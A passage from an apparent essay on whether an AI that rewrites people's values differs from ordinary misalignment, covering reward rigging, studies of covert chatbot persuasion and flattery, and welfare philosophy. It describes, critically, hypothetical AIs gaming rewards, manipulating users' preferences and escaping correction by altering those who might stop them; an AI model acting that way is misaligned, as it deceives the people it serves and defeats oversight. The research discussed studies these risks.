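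A chess example shows why the stricter condition matters. A coin toss decides which colour an agent plays, and the agent normally earns its reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

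A learner can also rig the process by refusing to learn. In a simulation where both parents would have said doctor, the learner avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It calculated its own score as 4.9 points because it was still formally undecided between the two goals, but it scored −0.1 by the doctor goal.

Nobody's mind changes in these examples. The AI in the town could likewise rig its survey by questioning only the residents who already wanted quiet rest. The definition of rigging covers both biased sampling and rewriting people's values, which supports the sceptic's view that rewriting values is one more way of corrupting a source of feedback.

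### The case that rewriting is different

These comparisons assume that the right goal doesn't change while the AI interferes with something else. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that their agent has a single, fixed task. The user on the grid always wants diamonds, so collecting rocks is always a mistake.

The townspeople, however, both produce the score and are the people the AI is supposed to serve, and what counts as serving them depends on what they value. Holding a match to a thermometer makes its reading wrong, but when the AI changes what people value, the score is still correct, since they really are as satisfied as they say. In an ordinary case of Goodhart's law, the measure stops tracking the target, whereas here the AI changes the target so that the measure is easy to satisfy.

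Carroll and colleagues give a milder example, in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although she might have been horrified if someone had told her at the start. An engineer looking for the fault would first have to decide whether the assistant should have served Alice's original preferences or her later ones.

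Several other arguments for treating rewriting as distinct are less secure. One, which Carroll made in his comment, is that rewriting can happen even when designers and users want the same thing. This does separate it from deliberate exploitation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards its own ends, for instance in commercially valuable directions. Benevolent designers would not want that, but they could still build the AI in the town. However, ordinary specification errors can also happen when designers mean well and want what users want, as with King Midas, who was both the designer and the user of his wish.

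Another argument is that an AI can change what people value even when its goal is to fulfil their values. The machine in Chalmers's warning has that goal, rather than a crude stand-in such as making people smile. The sceptic can reply that the designers only forgot to specify when those values are measured.

That reply works for the town, whose designers clearly meant the old values, but it works less well in general. A programmer who asks for smiles clearly doesn't want paralysed faces, and the only difficulty is expressing that. Few people want an AI to hold them for ever to what they value today, but a designer may have no settled view about which changes to allow. If so, the AI cannot simply have misread the designer's intention. Clear guidance is also hard to find in existing definitions of alignment. Carroll and colleagues compared eight and found that each either encouraged undesirable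 influence or was too cautious to be practical.

A last argument is that learning people's values more accurately does not solve the problem. Better measurement often helps with ordinary reward hacking, because a detector that can tell a real smile from a paralysed one removes a shortcut. But when Carroll and colleagues assumed an AI that already knew people's preferences and exactly how they would change, it still had an incentive to influence people. More knowledge may even make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that a model that understands a user's values, biases and emotional weak points can also persuade her more effectively.

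This argument holds only for an AI whose target can change. If the target is fixed, as in Hibbard's formula for people's earlier values or Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable processes, more accurate learning brings the AI closer to it. But there may not always be a definite fact to learn. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often form their preferences only when asked, and express different ones depending on whether they choose, rate or price the same options. If so, a survey of the old values would itself have shaped some of the answers.

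### Whether anyone could still notice

The strongest argument that changing people's values differs from ordinary misalignment is that, if it succeeds, nobody is left to complain. At first sight, the same is true of a successful lie. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had validated. Most of these users kept believing them and expressed no regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those in which users had adopted false beliefs got a thumbs up more often than average, so user feedback can miss deception too.

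The two cases differ in how residents react when they learn the truth. Residents who believed the false repair report will be angry when they find a puddle in the attic, because they still want a dry house. Rewritten residents could read a full account of what the AI did to them and still report 95, so the AI has nothing to hide from them. Sharma and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They found no confirmed case in which a chatbot had distorted a user's value judgments, but they warn that their method only detects harm that the user recognises within the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed completely would not see any harm.

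Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining an AI on people's latest preferences may also fail once it has influenced them, because they may ask to stay as they are. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in software, where an agent's old reward function cannot penalise the agent for replacing it because the agent is by then using the new one.

But all this assumes that the AI changes people's values thoroughly. If the townspeople came to want only rest but still disliked manipulation, they would object when they learned where their new wants came from. To prevent this, an AI would have to change their views about how values should form, as well as their views about housing and medicine.

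Earlier records can also restore a check. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an AI told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The AI cannot gain by influencing the writer, because the note is already written. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope *will* contain in an hour, the AI can write the note itself. In the town, a sealed survey from before the AI started work would show that people had rated a life of nothing but quiet rest at 10.

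The survey would show that people had changed, but not that anything had gone wrong. A town that had overcome an old prejudice would show a similar gap between its old and new answers. The survey would also cover only the futures that someone had thought to ask about, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that uninfluenceable learning requires people to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. Finally, the survey would matter only if someone cared about its results, and residents whose values had been changed might see their old answers as views they had outgrown.

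People whom the AI has not changed are a better safeguard. A woman visiting her brother in the town would notice that he no longer asked about her children, and she would know without a sealed survey that something had happened to him. As long as the AI runs one town in a large country, outsiders can detect that it has changed the residents' values about as easily as they can detect many other failures. The claim that nobody could notice is fully true only if the AI changes everyone who might object. That would take far more power than lying to a single user, but an AI that powerful would have a reason to change the outsiders if they could shut it down.

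### What the distinction changes in practice

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* describes how engineers usually discover a bad behaviour, patch the reward model and start again when a new one appears. This works only if someone recognises the behaviour as bad. Even years later, investigators who suspect a lie or a falsified survey can inspect the roofs or repeat the survey by hand, and count on the residents' support. If they suspect artificial pleasure, they can interrupt it and ask people again. But residents whose values have been rewritten may see nothing wrong and turn the investigators away.

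Showing that an AI rewrote people's values therefore requires preparation before it starts work. Someone has to record what people care about and why, and some people have to stay outside the AI's influence. The town also has to agree in advance who may stop the AI if the residents and the outsiders disagree, because afterwards the residents will see no reason to stop it.

Measuring outcomes directly would also help. *Position* (2026) contrasts evaluators that rely on approval with those that rely on results. A system can game the first kind by producing whatever the rater rewards, but an outcome "cannot be flattered", although someone can still measure it badly. A count of leaking roofs and untreated illnesses would stay high however content the residents became. But the decision to count them comes from the old values, and residents whose values had changed might well vote to stop paying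 the inspectors. The town would have to decide in advance how easily residents could cancel the inspections, and whether the AI's influence on them should affect that decision.

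## What experiments show about AI changing people's values

The town case assumes an AI that can change what people care about. Nobody has tested an AI on that scale, but researchers have measured how current chatbots affect their users, and a few have come close to measuring effects on values.

Changes in a person's values are hard to recognise. A woman who stops condemning a manager for promoting his niece may only have new beliefs about the case, or be in a better mood. If her values had changed, she would probably judge other cases differently too, and would still do so weeks later given the same facts.

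### A chatbot that argued about right and wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in this research in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again.

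In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene and had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. If she had rated the scene above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by citing the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure he was under. If she had rated it below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, for example by pointing to harm that the wrongdoer should have foreseen. If her rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenes again.

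| Rounds | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (same 26 people) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (all 47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (same 26 people) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The strict direction has only 26 people because the other 21 had rated none of their discussed scenes below 5.

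People's ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and had not moved back two weeks later. Average ratings barely changed after a neutral conversation. On average, the chatbot softened people's verdicts but did not move them across the midpoint of the scale.

Teng and colleagues report widely varying effect sizes. Measured as Cohen's *d*, a difference divided by the spread of the scores, the effect is 0.18 for their combined measure of persuasion just after the conversation, 0.74 for leniency, 1.58 for strictness, and above 2 for strictness two weeks later. Dividing the immediate shifts in leniency and strictness by the spread of the ratings themselves gives lower figures, about 0.45 and 0.95.

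The chatbot argued for a higher or lower rating depending on the participant's starting rating, so part of the shift could be *regression to the mean*. A participant who gives a scene a 3 may be feeling unusually forgiving, and will probably rate it higher next time even if nobody argues with her. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral-conversation scenes in half by starting rating. Ratings did not change noticeably in either half over five minutes. Regression is therefore unlikely to explain the immediate shift, although participants may have remembered the ratings they had just given and repeated them.

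The two-week result is less secure. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were, which Teng and colleagues interpret as lasting persuasion. But by then ratings had also fallen for the neutral-conversation scenes that started above 5, so the gap between the two sets of scenes, which is the measure of the chatbot's effect, had narrowed. In the strict direction, the equivalent comparison was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says the effect grew over the two weeks, but the further movement was small enough to be chance.

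The chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, and five minutes of even-handed discussion might also have moved ratings there, by reminding people of considerations they had overlooked. The neutral conversations did not include such a discussion, so it is hard to know how much of the shift came from the chatbot's hidden aim.

Teng and colleagues chose scenes that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the immorality scale, often without much confidence, so that ratings could move both ways. Such verdicts are presumably the easiest to change. They also asked how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings did not reliably change, and when it argued for strictness, they rose significantly only at the two-week follow-up. Teng and colleagues think this is partly because they had told the chatbot to target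 immorality ratings and not punishment. If so, the chatbot probably changed opinions about particular scenes more than the values behind them, since a person who had come to care less about fairness would presumably also want milder punishment for favouritism.

### How much moral verdicts change by themselves

People also change their moral judgments when no AI is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details like years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The main results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new order each time.

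When people saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Some people relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them or because they were tired. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each consideration. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone's preferences changed.

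Random changes of this kind mostly cancel out in an average, so they can't explain why a whole group moves in one direction. But they make a single changed verdict weak evidence about one person's values. They also cause regression to the mean in an experiment that sorts people by their first answer.

### Measuring values directly

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used a questionnaire about values themselves, developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Respondents read descriptions of people with various aims and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. The answers show how much weight someone gives to personal aims, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others.

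Two hundred American adults each gave written advice on three real dilemmas and filled in part of the questionnaire after each. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Rahman and colleagues had told the models to help people think, without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations.

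Those who chatted shifted towards personal aims by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did, depending on the model. Most of the shift came from higher scores for ambition and status, while people's own ratings of their concern for others hardly fell. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the difference. The difference had disappeared after the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI in about six minutes.

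Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active while a person makes a judgement from her underlying priorities, which usually change over years. A value held for its own sake does not normally come and go in six minutes, so the chat probably brought personal aims to mind for a while. That could still matter to someone who makes a big decision straight after talking to a chatbot, especially as nobody had told the models to favour personal aims.

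More lasting changes are possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to shift people's values without using chatbots, for instance by asking them to analyse their reasons for holding a particular value. The effects were small to medium, and one 30-minute exercise still had a measurable effect four weeks later.

### Political persuasion

The best evidence on how long persuasion by AI lasts concerns political attitudes, which mix values with beliefs about what policies do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults exchanged two to ten messages with a model that tried to persuade them of a given position. Conversation with GPT-4o changed their agreement 41% more than a fixed message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

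Those participants had agreed to a political discussion with a persuasive chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups:

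- For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- A second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- A third group used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open argument moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open argument by 21 points.

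Openings to bring up basic income were rare, even though the researchers had picked it as a topic that touches on work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics news story and topic suggestions to the service, but 40% of the group still never saw the argument. The scarcity of openings doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among users who received the argument, the estimated shift was only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was building.

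Users in the first group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This casts some doubt on Teng and colleagues' belief that their participants were unaware of the manipulation. They inferred this because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but a person can notice that a chatbot is taking sides and still like it.

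Chatbot persuasion partly lasted in a side experiment by Velez and colleagues. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. In their questions on basic income, they also asked whether everyone should be guaranteed enough money to live on, which comes close to asking about a value. But people's answers depend partly on what they think such a guarantee would cost and whether they think others would stop working, so a good argument could change their answers without changing what they care about.

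Writing with an AI can also influence attitudes. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people wrote about a debated issue with an assistant biased towards one side, and later reported attitudes closer to that side. Most participants were unaware of the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. The same suggestions moved attitudes more when the help was interactive than when they appeared as fixed text. This may be because people work out what they think partly from what they have written. In Rahman and colleagues' own experiment, participants' advice reused words and ideas from their own conversations with the model. The writing experiments, like the political ones, measured opinions on specific issues.

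### Flattery and borrowed judgements

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those it flattered rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. Whether the researchers attributed the reply to an AI or a human made no significant difference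 to these judgements. Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

Someone who refuses to apologise to a friend may care about the friendship as much as before but think she did nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, also found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Its users may therefore have judged by their usual values after hearing only one side of the dispute. The researchers took these measurements straight after the exchange, so the results show little about whether the effect lasts.

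People sometimes ask an AI to make value judgements for them. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that 7,883, or about one in 190, had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's value judgements. Anthropic, where Sharma and some of the other researchers worked, puts the severe cases at roughly one in 2,100. Typically, a user asked whether she was in the wrong or whether her partner was manipulating her, and Claude gave a firm verdict, such as calling the partner toxic, without helping her work out her own view. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

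These figures count conversations in which Claude's values could have replaced the user's, but Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in this sample where they did. Among conversations that users had rated, those with the potential for distorted value judgements got more approval than average, while those with signs of actual distortion got less. These signs often included regret, and a user who regrets a judgement because it doesn't reflect what she cares about still has her old values.

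The method would miss slower changes because it looks at one conversation at a time. Someone might ask an AI for moral verdicts every week for a year and gradually adopt its standards without any single conversation looking unusual. Personalised models may also change how people ask for help. In *Tailored to you*, people whose model remembered earlier conversations or had their survey answers sought advice and shared information differently from those whose model had no personal data.

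### Recommender systems

Recommender systems have influenced far more people than chatbots have, and for far longer. If Russell is right that they have made users more extreme, they may already have changed what many people want.

The simulations in the section on training show that a recommender can gain by shifting its users' preferences. Some platforms have used methods that could exploit this. Facebook, for instance, has experimented with reinforcement learning that can take later rewards into account when deciding which notifications to send. There are also many stories of people who became politically extreme after months of watching partisan television or online videos, and recommenders help decide which videos people see.

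These stories don't let us separate the effect of the videos from the effect of whatever made someone want to watch them. Extreme videos also attract clicks immediately, so training would favour them even if they left every viewer's tastes unchanged. A single recommendation probably changes a person very little, so any later gain from changing her is small compared with the immediate click, and hard to detect among everything else that affects her behaviour.

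Even when videos change a viewer, they may change her beliefs rather than her values, though the two are hard to separate on an issue like abortion. A convincing test would randomly assign people to different recommenders for months, track what they clicked on, and measure what they cared about before, during and some time after the experiment.

### How far this is from the town

In the town, people's rating of a life of quiet rest rises from 10 to 95 out of 100. The largest average shift that Teng and colleagues measured was less than a fifth of their scale, and it concerned single scenes that people were often unsure about. The two scales measure different things, so the comparison is rough.

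The gap in breadth is larger, because the townspeople stop caring about their health, families, work and homes all at once, while the chatbots changed one opinion, or one small group of opinions, at a time. Only one of these chatbot experiments used a full values questionnaire, and the shift it found faded within minutes. None of the experiments tested whether people approve of the result after learning how it came about, as the townspeople do. Current chatbots can change opinions, sometimes for weeks, but nobody has shown that they can replace what a person cares about.

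These results don't put a limit on what a more capable AI could do. The chatbots mostly followed written instructions, and nobody had trained them to change people's values. They could only talk to people, for between a few minutes and eight weeks, and Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained so that users would not become suspicious. An AI that ran a town could influence its schools, jobs and clinics for decades, which is closer to the time over which people's values normally change. The machine that Muehlhauser and Helm imagined would restructure people's brains directly, without needing to persuade them, and experiments with conversation provide no evidence about whether that is possible.

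## Whether being content is enough for a good life

Suppose an AI changed what the people of a town value, so that they wanted only quiet rest. Whether this made their lives worse depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call *welfare* or *well-being*. Whether the AI had any right to do it is a separate question, because people can benefit from something they never agreed to.

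### Four theories of welfare

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts theories of welfare into three families. According to *hedonism*, the best life for someone is the happiest one, and most modern hedonists add that only pleasure is good for a person and only pain is bad. According to *desire-fulfilment* theories, the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils their desires. According to *objective list* theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of dignity.

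A fourth group, *life-satisfaction* theories, equates welfare with a person's own judgment of her life as a whole. That judgment can differ from how much pleasure she feels. A nurse may be satisfied with an exhausting life, and someone who enjoys every evening may think he is wasting his life.

| Theory | What it measures in the rewritten town | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How pleasant the residents' experiences are | Depends on what quiet rest feels like |
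| Life satisfaction | The residents' verdict on their own lives | Excellent |
| Desire fulfilment | Whether they get what they want | Excellent, if only the new desires count |
| Objective list | How much love, knowledge, achievement and freedom they have | Poor |

The AI's survey measures satisfaction, so the score of 95 is direct evidence that people are living well only if a life-satisfaction theory is correct. It is little evidence of how much pleasure they feel. People who want very little could be fully satisfied with mild comfort, and might enjoy their days less than they did when they had music and love affairs and rated the town at 50.

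Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, doubts that satisfaction is worth anything unless it is a pleasant feeling. A life-satisfaction theorist can answer that we should judge how well a person is doing by her own standards, not a philosopher's. That answer is less attractive in the town, where the AI chose people's standards for them because those standards were easy to meet.

### The case for welcoming the result

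For a hedonist, the best version of the town is one where quiet rest feels wonderful for life and involves no suffering. Anyone who objects to it has to say who is harmed, since the residents don't miss what they have lost. Tännsjö (2007), in *Narrow hedonism*, holds that each sentient being is at some "hedonic level" at each moment, fixed by how its whole experience feels, and that we ought to maximise the total. On his view, there is no separate class of higher pleasures whose loss could make the residents worse off, so if they are at a higher level when resting than they were as parents and carpenters, they are better off.

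Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that nothing can harm a person unless it changes what her experiences are like. He says that if unfelt losses could harm people, they could also harm the dead. But he thinks nothing can help or harm the dead. Van Gogh's posthumous fame, for example, does not make his life any less unfortunate. Bramble concludes that unfelt losses don't harm the living either. Parfit accepts that the two cases are linked but shows that one can reason from the living to the dead instead. Suppose a man's dearest wish is to be a good parent, but his mistakes ruin his children's lives and he never finds out. One may well think that his life went worse. It would then be odd to change one's mind if he had died before their lives were ruined.

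Even if Bramble is right, his principle doesn't show that the AI does the residents no harm. Rewriting the residents' values changes nearly everything they experience, including whether they ever again feel what it is like to love a child. The hedonist must also claim that these changes matter only through the pleasure and pain they bring.

Crisp defends that claim in a case much like the town's. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster, whose only pleasure resembles floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster can live as long as the soul likes. Most people choose Haydn, and Crisp thinks a hedonist can agree, because someone who enjoys wit and beauty may never get as much enjoyment from a warm bath, however long it lasts. The angel in charge then offers to change the soul's desires so that it would want the oyster's experiences very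 strongly throughout its life. Crisp concludes that the hedonist must "bite the bullet" and call the oyster's life better for that soul. He thinks we are reluctant to agree because we judge by our own strong preference for a life like Haydn's. A hedonist could likewise dismiss the townspeople's original 10 for quiet rest as a record of what they happened to like at the time.

Bramble gives two examples to show that a pleasure can be good for someone who opposes it. Testy Tom, an old man who despises the Beatles, is horrified to find himself enjoying one of their songs. Disgruntled Dick, a retired colonel, has renounced love as weakness but feels it anyway when his long-lost daughter comes back. Bramble thinks Tom is better off in one respect and that Dick's feelings could be the best thing that ever happened to him. I find Dick's case persuasive, but that may be because he regains the love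 of a daughter, which is the sort of thing the AI takes away.

### Why hedonists can disagree about the town

Crisp's argument about the oyster assumes that an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it, so that a stronger desire means more pleasure. Bramble holds that pleasures are pleasant because of how they feel. On his theory, the AI would gain nothing for the residents by making them want rest more. It would have to make rest feel better. (Bramble lists Crisp's later work among the defences of this second theory, so Crisp may no longer accept his own argument.)

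Bramble also thinks variety matters. On his view, a pleasure that offers nothing new in kind does not in itself make a whole life better, though it may refresh a person for other things. He uses this to explain why a man who spends decades happily having sex with pigs has a poor life, however long it lasts. Love, learning and art keep producing new pleasures, while bodily pleasures soon repeat themselves. The thousandth afternoon of quiet rest would therefore add nothing in itself to a resident's life. Bramble defines harm as making someone's whole life worse than it would otherwise have been, so a hedonist of his kind can count the residents as victims, because they would have had richer pleasures in a repaired town.

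Bramble's final statement of the theory treats repeated pain the same way as repeated pleasure, so a tenth year of the same headache would not in itself make a life worse, which is hard to believe. An AI could also avoid the objection by giving people a taste for a hundred easy pleasures instead of one.

Parfit suggests a compromise between hedonism and the objective list, on which a good life needs both pleasure and things like knowledge and love. Knowledge and love may be worth little to someone who takes no pleasure in them, and pleasure may be worth little when its object is trivial. This also answers a common objection to objective lists, that something can hardly be good for a person if she feels nothing for it. The rewritten residents have only the pleasure. Sending their children home to them wouldn't be enough to supply what is missing, because they no longer care about their children.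 On Parfit's compromise, the AI harmed the residents by destroying a combination they had before.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A user would float in a tank with electrodes in her brain, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would forget that she had plugged in. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need her outside. The argument runs as follows:

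1. If hedonism is true, only how a life feels from the inside matters to how good it is for the person living it.
2. A life in the machine could feel at least as good as any real life.
3. So if hedonism is true, no real life is better for a person than the best life in the machine.
4. Most people would refuse to plug in for life, and judge that it would not be best for them.
5. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters to how well their lives go.
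6. So hedonism is probably false.

Nozick suggested three things that might matter to people besides how their lives feel. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in the experience machine's tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that humans did not make.

The fifth step is the argument's weak point. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, points out that most people may value something that isn't valuable, so the argument works only if no better explanation is available for their refusal to enter the machine. Experimenters have spent fifteen years looking for a better explanation.

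### What people choose, and why

Weijers put Nozick's scenario to students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 of 79 chose reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Löhr tested whether philosophers' training protects them from such errors and found evidence that it does not. According to Buscicchi, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case wrongly, compared with 39% of the lay people.

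Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a program and being offered the chance to unplug. He told some students nothing about their real life, others that they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most should want to leave it. De Brigard attributed the students' answers to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are.

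But his version doesn't remove the bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove it with a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside, with nearly all his best experiences inside. Rowland (2017) used the same stranger in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* but made the two lives equally enjoyable.

| Scenario | Chose the machine |
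|---|---:|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| Already plugged in, real life not described | 46% |
| Already plugged in, real life is in prison | 87% |
| Already plugged in, real life is rich and in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, machine far more enjoyable | 55% |
| Boris, both lives equally enjoyable | 10% |

De Brigard had only 24 students in each group and never gave any of them Nozick's original, so the contrast with the first row is rough. Weijers's own series is better evidence. Weijers (2018), in slides for a talk titled *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the 40-point rise from Nozick's version to Boris into steps: 16 points from removing distractions, 12 from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 from making neither life the status quo. On those figures, status quo bias explains part of people's refusal but not most of it.

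Another, less embarrassing explanation for refusing to leave is that people are rationally holding on to things they value, such as their friends. Basil Smith makes this argument in a reply that Weijers (2019) describes in *There's No Place Like Home*. Weijers tested the importance of relationships with another version of the machine. Of 140 Americans, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in it. That rose to 68% among a further 101 who read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, although in both cases they would never meet the real people again. Much of the apparent preference for reality may therefore be an unwillingness to leave particular people.

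Rowland, by contrast, found that 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris when pleasure was equal. Buscicchi objects that Rowland offered no option for calling the lives equally good, and that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality when it means no loss of pleasure. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, and that most explained why reality mattered. Together, the studies don't give Nozick a refutation of hedonism. Most people seem to give reality some weight, but many will trade it for enough pleasure. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks biases may explain the original refusals, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

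If people prefer whatever life they already have, that affects the town's figures too. Dislike of change may explain some of people's original hostility to a life of rest and, once they were living it, some of their approval.

### Why the machine is a poor model of the town

Users of Nozick's machine are wrong about almost everything, and much of his later discussion, from 1989, concerns this error. He describes a man who is proud of his work and his marriage while his critics laugh at him and his wife deceives him, and says that few of us would wish such a life on our children. The residents whose values the AI changed are not mistaken in this way, since they know that their roofs leak and that they have stopped visiting their mothers.

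Two of Nozick's objections still apply. The residents no longer do much, and they have become shallow people. He gives "bovine contentment" as an example of a happy but shallow life. He also imagines a *transformation machine*, which turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, and is sure that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine. The transformation machine is closer to rewriting people's values, but it follows its user's wishes, whereas the AI in the town ignores the residents' wishes.

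Nozick says that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it". If it mattered only because people wanted it, an AI could remove the loss by removing the desire. To use his argument against rewriting people's values, one has to say the same about love, knowledge and activity, which means accepting something like an objective list of goods. The experiments can't establish that these things matter whether or not people desire them, because everyone who took part still desired them.

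Two studies that Buscicchi describes come closer to the town. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel good without changing how they see the world, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill gives people feelings that may not suit their circumstances, but it doesn't deceive them. Inglis imagined a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure with no virtual world, and put every sentient being in it. Only 5.3% of participants called this a good future that we should want. No one in it is deceived or left behind, so the usual explanations for refusing Nozick's machine don't apply. Buscicchi warns that participants may have been disgusted, imagined being bored, or answered a moral question instead of one about welfare. I think the result still counts against the claim that people object to such futures only because of the illusion.

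### Brave New World

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) raises the same question about a whole society. Its government grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes and conditions them from infancy to like the life of their caste. Adults take soma, a pleasant drug, whenever something upsets them. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, defends the system by saying that people get what they want and never want what they can't get. John, who grew up outside this society reading Shakespeare, claims the right to be unhappy.

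The novel is not a clean test of hedonism, because it includes harms that a hedonist can also condemn. The state stunts the lower castes before birth, Mond sends misfits to remote islands, and John kills himself. To isolate the disagreement, we have to remove these victims and imagine a society in which everyone is healthy and cheerful, but nobody has a family, reads a serious book or does original science. This society is less horrifying, but I suspect many readers would still find a good deal of horror in it.

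The loss of old values can't explain what remains. Huxley's case is more useful here than the town because nearly all his citizens have liked the same things since childhood. No earlier self would have rated their lives at 10. Anyone who thinks they are still missing something must believe that love or knowledge would be good for people who have never wanted it. Someone who rejects that belief may still object to what the AI did in the town, but only because its residents once cared about other things.

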